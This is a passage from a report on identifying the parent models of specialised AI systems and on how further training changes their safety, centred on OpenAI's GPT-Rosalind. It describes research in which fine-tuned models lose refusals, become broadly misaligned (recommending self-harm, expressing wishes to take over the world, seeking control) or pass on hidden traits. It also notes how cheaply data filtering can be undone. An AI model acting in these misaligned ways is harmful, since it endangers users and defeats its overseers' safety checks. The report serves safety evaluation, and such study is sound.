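Several methods from 2026 compare summaries of the weights instead of pairing up units. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses singular values, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Shuffling a matrix's rows doesn't change its singular values, so it would not hide a model's parent from this method. *modelDNA* (2026) samples the weights and also tries to identify which models were merged. The field has not settled on one approach, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints fail to distinguish models in many lineage problems.

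The tests by Zhu and colleagues can show that two models are related but not how. A parent and child give the same kind of result as two children of one parent, so a tester needs release dates or other evidence to distinguish the two cases. The tests also treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because it started from different weights.

### Comparing answers

When a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The researchers give the suspect model and a candidate parent the same short, random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts with obvious continuations, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would complete them the same way.

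The number of matches means little without a baseline, so Nikolić and colleagues also compare the suspect with control models that are definitely not its ancestors. They conclude that the candidate is the parent only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

The test was tried on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (recall). Choosing prompts on which the possible parents disagreed gave similar results with only 500.

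Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With enough data, the test picks up small similarities unrelated to descent. A tiny *p*-value shows that the extra agreement is real, but the tester still has to work out what caused it.

The controls matter even more. Precision fell below 10% when Nikolić and colleagues tested a varied set of models, including medical and coding ones, with only four randomly chosen controls. Two independently built medical models may give similar answers because they learned the same subject, so a test of a biology model should include other biology models among its controls.

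### A worked example

Suppose a suspected biology model matches a candidate parent on 640 of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest unrelated model on 520. (These figures are invented.) The two proportions are *p*₁ = 0.64 and *p*₂ = 0.52, and the pooled proportion is *p* = (640 + 520) ÷ 2,000 = 0.58. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.0221 ≈ 5.4

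If the suspect were no closer to the candidate than to the unrelated model, a *z* this large would occur about three times in 100 million tests.

Each extra control raises the chance of a false positive, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest *p*-value, from the closest control, is about 0.00000003, so all ten comparisons pass easily.

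The formula for *z* is meant for counts from independent samples, but here every model gets the same prompts. McNemar's test is better for such paired data. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models matched the suspect. If the candidate alone matched on *b* prompts and the control alone on *c*, then *z* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*).

In this example *b* − *c* is always 120, but *b* + *c* depends on how much the matches overlap. If the control matched only where the candidate did too, *b* is 120 and *c* is 0, so *z* ≈ 11. With the smallest possible overlap, *b* is 480 and *c* is 360, so *z* ≈ 4.1, which is still a strong result.

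Both formulas also assume that outcomes on different prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 questions, each reworded ten times, and the rewording never changed the outcome, the tester would have only 100 independent results. The first *z* would fall from 5.4 to about 1.7, which is barely significant. A thousand prompts about the same few proteins could cause a milder version of this problem.

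### Shared mistakes and traces of training order

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test for descent using unusual mistakes, which are better evidence than correct answers. They collect multiple-choice questions on which the suspected parent, however the options are ordered, confidently picks the same wrong answer, one that unrelated models rarely pick. They then ask the suspected descendant the same questions.

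In one demonstration, the parent was the general model Qwen-2.5-7B. On 40 questions chosen this way, its fine-tuned descendant gave the same answer as the parent 39 times. An unrelated model did so 10 times, as expected from guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, as the descendant agreed with the parent 32 times and the unrelated model did so 21 times.

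Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models and identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. That error rate is fine for checking one well-founded suspicion but a problem for a broad search. Among 10,000 pairs of which 100 were related, the test would identify about 88 related pairs and wrongly flag about 99 unrelated ones.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. Its method avoids this problem by looking for traces of the order in which the parent saw its training examples. Models tend to remember later examples slightly better, and a descendant inherits this pattern. If the developer shuffled the examples randomly, an independent model would share the pattern only by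 chance, even if it was trained on the same text.

The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the parent's training examples and correlates those probabilities with the order in which the examples were used to train the parent. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and got *p*-values of about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. Another version of the test needs only text generated by the suspect model, sometimes just a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the parent's training with the examples reshuffled. Both versions require the parent's training order, which usually only its developer has.

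### Other reasons for a match or a mismatch

Distillation can make a model's answers resemble its teacher's, so a tester who compares only answers may mistake the teacher for the parent. For example, ether0's answers might resemble those of both its parent, Mistral's model, and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but its weights should resemble only those of Mistral's model. When the weights are public, a tester can compare both weights and answers to tell the parent from the teacher. With a closed model, a match in answers could come from descent, distillation or shared data.

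Safeguards can also affect the result. Claude Fable 5 reroutes flagged biology questions to a less capable model, so someone who tested it with virology prompts might fingerprint that model instead. Prompts about everyday subjects would mostly avoid this. A developer who knew about a test could also deliberately alter the answers, and neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues claim that their methods would withstand that.

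A parent model can't be a candidate if its developer never released it. If a biology model came from an unreleased checkpoint, its closest public relative might be a general model trained from the same checkpoint. The test would probably identify this sibling as the parent.

### Which tests could work on GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has named GPT-5.5 as the parent of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so a test of parentage would check that claim. Few people could run such a test, because OpenAI has not released either model's weights and controls access to GPT-Rosalind.

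| Test | What the tester needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights of both models | OpenAI, or an auditor with access to its weights |
| Matching next tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from both models and from controls | An approved customer, if OpenAI allows this use |
| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Token probabilities from GPT-5.5 and answers from GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI, or an approved customer if OpenAI supplies the probabilities |
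| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | GPT-5.5's training order and token probabilities from GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI, or an auditor to whom it gives a sample of the data |

An auditor could pair up hidden units, get a clear answer about the model's parent, and publish only the *p*-value, so OpenAI would not have to reveal any weights to the public. This test would add the most to OpenAI's own statement, though it couldn't show how much further training OpenAI had done.

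A customer's test would be harder to interpret. The customer could easily show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 resembles GPT-5.5 more than it resembles Claude or Gemini, but few people doubt that it descends from some OpenAI model. To find out which one, the customer would have to include several of OpenAI's general models as controls, and the differences could be small because those models may be related to each other or share much of their training data. Nikolić and colleagues also tested models of at most 4 billion parameters and looked only at the next token. GPT-Rosalind reasons before it answers, so a customer would do better to compare its final choices on multiple-choice questions.

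The test would be more useful for the models whose parents OpenAI has not clearly identified. Approved customers could compare GPT-Rosalind-6 with each general GPT-6 model that OpenAI offers. For the April model, a laboratory that saved its prompts and answers could give the same prompts to GPT-5.4 and other general models of the time, while OpenAI still offers them. Ordinary research questions are not ideal for this because good models often agree on the right answer, but it would be worth checking whether a general model repeats any odd mistakes in the saved answers.

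C2S-Scale and Gemma 2 are both open models, so anyone with enough storage could download them and compare their weights without needing permission. This would settle the slight doubt about whether C2S-Scale started from Gemma 2's weights.

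## Experiments on how further training changes a model's safety

A buyer who has identified a specialised model's parent can look up how the parent did in safety tests. Those results apply to the specialised model only if the later training preserved whatever the tests measured. Researchers study this by testing a model before and after further training. Most use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a university can afford to train. The experiments closest to the life sciences mostly use medical data.

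### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary public collections of instructions and helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after this training, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

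One pass of training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% (from 18 of the 330 requests to 105) and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly instead, another harmless dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

The training objective helps explain the loss of safety. Fine-tuning lowers the sum of −log *p*(answer | question) over the training examples. If every example is a helpful answer to a harmless question, nothing in that sum rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, and the training may make it more likely to comply with requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model partly forgets its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with it. Larger adjustments to the weights at each step generally reduced safety more, while extra passes through the data did not always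 reduce it further.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar losses after researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on datasets such as school mathematics problems and computer code. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes fine-tuning chat models on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service. The share of a benchmark's adversarial prompts that the models strongly refused fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the messages still contained personal information.

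### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medical fine-tuning can have the same effect. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a small Llama 3.2 model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to make it a clinical assistant. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on a medical exam benchmark stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

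Further training reduces safety much more in some models than in others. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 medical questions that call for refusal or caution, many of which look like professional enquiries. Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical model also based on Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. Another medical version of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. That is still about three times the general model's rate, and with 1,100 questions the increase is too large to be chance.

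The figure for UltraMedical may overstate the effect of medical training. Li and colleagues compare it with the Instruct version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained to refuse. If UltraMedical's developers started from the pretrained base model, medical training could not have removed those refusals because the model never had them. The experiment in *SafeTune* avoids this uncertainty because the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves.

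Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no consistent effect of medical training on safety. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts by putting each model in charge of a simulated hospital robot and giving it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The medical model broke medical ethics less often in 7 of the 14 pairs, and its violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.451). Some models became safer after medical training and others less safe, and these changes largely cancelled out.

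In the robot study, UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, the opposite of the MedHarm result. Both results could be right. The Llama models in the robot study had an average violation rate of 80.7%, which left little room for further training to make them less safe. The studies also tested different skills, since refusing to answer a written question about poisons is different from refusing to push a patient out of bed.

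Such disagreements seem to be common. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on one safety benchmark while getting worse on another. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose replies were so incoherent that automated safety judgements became unreliable. An incoherent reply may count as harmless, but it is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

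A medical model that refuses every harmful request can still be unsafe if it abandons a correct clinical judgement when a patient contradicts the evidence. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested for this in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, for example with patients who deny alcohol use despite laboratory results that point to it. The general Qwen3-8B abandoned 9 of its 33 correct judgements (27%), and a medically fine-tuned version abandoned 14 of 28 (50%). Shen and colleagues conclude that the medical training amplified an existing weakness, but the samples are small and a simple comparison of the two proportions gives *p* ≈ 0.07, so the result is suggestive at best.

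### Keeping refusals or putting them back

The obvious remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples added to the data, the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Adding more than 250 examples made little further difference, and the rate stayed well above 5.5% in every case. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had first trained the model's refusals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas the remedy used only example responses.

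Researchers can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*, the best method blended the clinical assistant's weights with those of a safer reference model, layer by layer. Refusals rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost, and its medical score hardly changed. A cruder repair cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, so a repaired model needs testing as much as a newly fine-tuned one.

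The method of specialisation may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check maintains a model's safety guardrails. This is plausible because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying somebody else's, so it may change less. If the claim holds for biology, a model like OwkinZero, which Owkin trained on rewards alone, should keep more of its parent model's refusals than a model trained on worked examples.

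The reward can discourage refusals, though. Under Owkin's scoring, a well-formatted answer that chose the wrong option earned three points, while a refusal that chose no option could earn at most two. Training would therefore have taught the starting model to guess on any question it refused. Owkin's questions about genes and drug targets probably prompted few refusals from Qwen3, but the same scoring on questions about pathogens could make a model refuse less often.

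FutureHouse handled the problem by waiting until the end of ether0's training to teach it to refuse certain chemical requests. That order makes sense because no later specialisation could weaken the new refusals unless someone else trained the model further.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Further training can also change how a model responds to harmless prompts, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw this in 2025 when they used 6,000 programming requests to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests it would once have declined. Emergent misalignment affects a much wider range of prompts, well beyond the subject of the training.

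*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, extended the experiment to subjects including health and science. For each subject, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any of these subjects caused substantial misalignment, more than training on the flawed code did. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones, even though they are harder to spot by reading the training data.

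Turner and colleagues likewise trained models on bad medical advice in 2025. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on such data can recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world.

The medical data in these experiments were deliberately faulty. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment. The experiments are therefore a warning about errors in the data, and perhaps about particular kinds of error, but they give no reason to think that training on sound medicine or biology makes a model malicious.

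Real training sets can contain many errors, and FutureHouse knowingly kept wrong answers among ether0's first worked examples. A failed attempt at drawing a molecule is very different from advice that would hurt a patient, and there is no evidence that these answers made ether0 less safe. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined towards "evilness", so errors may not need to be dangerous themselves to make a model less safe. Developers who train a model on flawed scientific answers therefore have a reason to test its behaviour outside science.

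Papers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it as consistent in only 2 of 12 open models. Those two are from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and have more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned their assigned task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

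Mixing ordinary material into the training data may also help. *Activation Oracles* trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers to 18% (±8 points) of test questions. The effect on both medical models was negligible.

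But a null result like this may depend on which questions the testers ask. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work from 2026 in which diluting the bad data, or following it with harmless training, hid the misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training material. Testers of a biology model should therefore also use prompts that resemble its training examples, which is difficult when the developer hasn't described them.

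The kind of misconduct also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tended to make harmful recommendations. A test written for one kind of misconduct could therefore miss the other. Researchers have not settled why narrow training affects behaviour so widely.

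### Traits that pass between related models

Lineage can affect safety more directly through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits even though the teacher's outputs contain no reference to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up misalignment, or a fondness for owls, from sequences of numbers. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

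The effect depends on the teacher and student being related models. It occurred when both were the same underlying model, for example when GPT-4.1 taught GPT-4.1. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights could matter.

Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that earlier training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. On the number sequences, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The sign of

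*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖²

determines whether that step takes it the same way the teacher went. A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst not at all, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from unrelated weights, *d* would have no particular meaning for it, and the argument would fail.

The calculation covers a single small step and a teacher whose trait is in its weights, but in some experiments the researchers gave the teacher its trait through a prompt. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the use of simple traits, such as favourite animals, a limitation of the study. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a small Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributes the effect to a particular fine-tuning method,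 notes that OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Outsiders therefore can't easily check that explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

If the effect holds for more serious traits, developers should consider whether the model that writes their training examples is related to the one they are training. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's model are not known to be related, so R1's examples were less likely to pass hidden traits to ether0. But FutureHouse's specialist models, which wrote most of the examples for ether0's second round of fine-tuning, descended from the same Mistral model as ether0. Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass between models in a similar situation. FutureHouse filtered out wrong answers and bad reasoning, but this would not have removed a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

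Switching to an unrelated teacher would make reading the examples a better check on what the student might learn, though the student can still learn mistakes that are visible in the examples.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could train them further, so testing only the released versions would have missed the models others might make from them. OpenAI therefore trained a dangerous specialised variant itself, kept it private and measured what it could do.

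In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser. The resulting model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" for biology under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

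OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the test and agreed that the specially trained version had not reached the High threshold. These results contributed to the company's decision to release the models.

Testing a version of the model trained specifically for hazardous biology is a better basis for judging future variants than testing refusals, because it doesn't depend on refusals lasting. If that version stays below a threshold, a drug-discovery assistant built from the same model with less effort should stay below it too. The inference fails once someone finds a better training method or spends more than the original testers did. OpenAI had an advantage over most outsiders in 2025, but training methods have improved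 since.

The comparison with other open models is a weaker argument. It shows that one release added little to what people could already download. If every developer relied on it instead of a fixed threshold, each new model could be slightly more capable than the last and still pass, and after enough releases the total increase could be large.

OpenAI also ran the test, judged the result and decided to release the model. It had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, but it published its method, so others can repeat the test on the same weights. Outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to do this with a closed model.

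### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

A refusal keeps a model from using hazardous knowledge it has. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it, by removing hazardous material from the training data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this filtering on language models and found it much more durable than safeguards added later.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 305 million tokens, to recover the performance it had lost through data filtering. Safeguards added in post-training can fail within a few hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longer process would still now cost less than $100 in computing for someone who had suitable data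 and knew how to train a model.

They then ran a similar experiment on biological sequence models. They trained versions of ESM-2, a protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

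In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered this correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. The effect of filtering on viral proteins grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the improvements were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. A developer could therefore filter out viral proteins with little harm to most other protein research.

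The protection was uneven. Most of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some others barely changed, presumably because the model could apply what it had learned from ordinary proteins. An average can therefore mislead about how well filtering works for any particular hazard.

The effect of filtering also didn't last, as further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size for about $80 or less. For the largest model, this training took less than half a percent of the computing needed for pretraining, by a standard estimate. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may be harder to undo in bigger models, but Maiwald and colleagues did not test any above 3 billion parameters.

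Evo 2, whose training data excluded human viruses, is the best-known case of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 on excluded genomes in 2025 and improved some of its abilities that could be misused. It is unclear how much the filtering had achieved before this, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) presents tests to assess how well filtering works. They examine the model's internal activity as well as its outputs, which could reveal knowledge that the outputs alone do not show.

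These experiments suggest that ordinary specialisation is less likely to fill gaps in a model's knowledge than to weaken its refusals. Training on customer-service messages can weaken refusals, but it can't teach the model virology. However, a developer that continued pretraining a filtered general model on millions of biomedical papers could supply the missing knowledge without meaning to, unless it filtered those papers too. A claim that the parent model never learned hazardous biology therefore applies to the specialised model only if the developer can also account for the added data. OpenAI says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, but general biology papers can contain some virology.

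### From small open models to a commercial variant

Experiments on small open models are enough to show that a parent model's refusals don't always survive further training. Researchers can also train two copies of a model on different data and keep everything else the same, which lets them separate causes that they can't separate by studying finished products. But these experiments are a poor guide to how much a particular commercial variant has changed.

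Model size affects these results, but not always in the same direction. Larger models showed more severe emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger open models tended to obey fewer harmful instructions, and Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Extrapolating from a model with 3 billion parameters to one like GPT-5.5 could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

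Unlike most of these researchers, a large developer also has the original safety data and can repeat the full safety training after adding the biology, instead of mixing in a few hundred examples. OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 receives the same model-level safety training as GPT-5.5, which might prevent most accidental losses of safety. The experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are closer in scale, but they don't show whether this works, because they did not include a repeat of the developer's full safety training.

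Accidental loss of refusals may not be the main concern with a life sciences model. A developer may deliberately remove some refusals so that scientists can work, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The experiments on harmless fine-tuning, which used data such as ordinary consultations and booking messages, were not designed to test whether deliberate removal affects refusals on other subjects.

The two medical versions of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.8% and 61.2% of the questions, and this difference is a reason to test the actual variant. An approved tester could do this inexpensively by putting MedHarm's 1,100 questions to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 under the same conditions as GPT-5.5, which gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of them. A change of more than about 1.7 percentage points would be unlikely to be chance.

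## How the safety of GPT-Rosalind was evaluated

According to the June 2026 system card, OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 directly for biological and chemical hazards, but relied on results from its parent model, GPT-5.5, for several other risks. OpenAI also changed the model's refusals and the protections around it.

| Tested anew | Carried over from GPT-5.5 | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: six tests, with scores | AI self-improvement: GPT-5.5's assessment | OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions | Vetting of customers |
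| Cybersecurity: "at or below the level of GPT-5.5", without scores | General conduct outside biology: no separate results | No automated system blocks unsafe answers in real time | Monitoring, with the option to revoke access |
| | | | Contracts that require customers to keep the model secure |

OpenAI describes trusted access as "the primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind. Checks on who is using the model now provide much of the protection that refusals and filters provide for GPT-5.5.

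OpenAI still trained both models to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore has to distinguish sophisticated questions, which it should answer, from malicious ones. This is difficult because a vaccine developer and a terrorist could ask the same question about a pathogen.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI rates its models under its policy on severe harm, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025 version, cited in the June card). It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical.

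In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. A novice is anyone with basic relevant technical training, and the help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A model has Critical capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

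OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Its policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, and concluded that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was below Critical.

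Neither threshold is a test score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the High threshold does not specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. This vagueness had little effect on the decision about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI treated as High anyway, but it makes the label less informative. "High" covers models ranging from one that barely helps a novice to one just short of Critical, so a specialised variant could be considerably more hazardous than its parent and still receive the same rating.

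### What the hazard tests measured

OpenAI gave scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer.

| Purpose of the test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
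| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Recognising which proteins bind a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds gene-regulating proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

The rows use different scoring, so readers can compare models within a row but not scores across rows. For the knowledge test, OpenAI scored the consensus of 32 answers to each question. For protein binding, it used a measure that normally counts a success if any of four attempts is right. The other tests use single attempts.

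In two of the tests, the model has to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. One has 108 questions on published protocols. For the other, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, with an error in the procedure and a description of the failed result. Because these protocols aren't online, a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

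GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 9.2 percentage points higher than its parent on the unpublished protocols, the largest difference in the table. If each model had answered each of the 156 questions once, the margin of error would be about 11 points. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and OpenAI seems to have averaged several attempts (a score of 53.31% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions). The model also improved on LabWorkBench, which tests similar skills for beneficial purposes, so the gain is probably real.

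If so, training meant to help legitimate laboratories also improved a skill that OpenAI tracks as a hazard. This isn't surprising, since knowing how to fix a failed experiment helps with both legitimate and harmful work.

OpenAI created the multiple-choice knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific. It covers facts and practical know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find, across OpenAI's five stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher than its parent and about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro. At least on this test, a specialised model can apparently match a general one that uses far more computing.

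SecureBio supplied the virology questions, some of which have more than one correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 2.5 points below GPT-5.5 on them. OpenAI says this is the only test on which the specialised model did worse than its parent, but OpenAI's own figures show two other drops, both so small that they are effectively ties. On published protocols, the difference is about one question out of 108. On DNA design, the percentages correspond to 75 successes in 550 attempts for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5.

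The virology drop could be chance too. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 points would take around 3,000 questions, and OpenAI doesn't state how many it used. It says it did not specifically train the model on virology, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. Either way, the result is only mildly reassuring, because a model with roughly its parent's skill in virology and fewer refusals is more dangerous than the parent if misused.

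### Two tests of biological design

The protein and DNA tests are more relevant to the Critical threshold, because someone developing a new threat might need to design new biological parts. In the protein test, a model received five similar proteins that software had predicted with high confidence would bind the same target. Laboratory experiments had shown that only one did. The model had to work out which proteins bound, and could use a computer and a browser. OpenAI proposes 50% as the level of concern, arguing that errors accumulate over the many steps of a biology project.

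GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score of 3.1% is far below the level of concern, but it is also strangely low. A model that picked one protein at random would be right on 20% of its attempts and would succeed at least once in four attempts 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above the level of concern. The models probably scored low because OpenAI did not tell them how many proteins bound, so they named several, or none, and OpenAI marked those answers wrong. In that case, a user might get much better results just by mentioning that real binders are rare, and the low score is weak evidence that the models lack the underlying knowledge of biochemistry.

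In the DNA test, the model started from a random sequence of 3,000 letters and had to redesign it so that a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, would bind it strongly. OpenAI compared the designs with those of Ledidi, a freely available program, and set an 80% win rate as the threshold for significant ability. No model won more than 17% of the time. This is better evidence than the protein result because it shows that the models' own designs were usually worse than what anyone could already make with free software. But an agent that can run programs could use Ledidi itself, and the comparison doesn't measure how much that would help a novice.

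These scores go out of date quickly. By November, OpenAI was reporting laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models bound their targets. The June rating may still have been right for the June model, but a low design score for one generation does not mean the next will also score low.

### Skill without refusals

All six tests measure what a model can do, not whether it refuses. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, so that the scores approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. If OpenAI did so here, refusals don't explain GPT-5.5's lower score on unpublished protocols.

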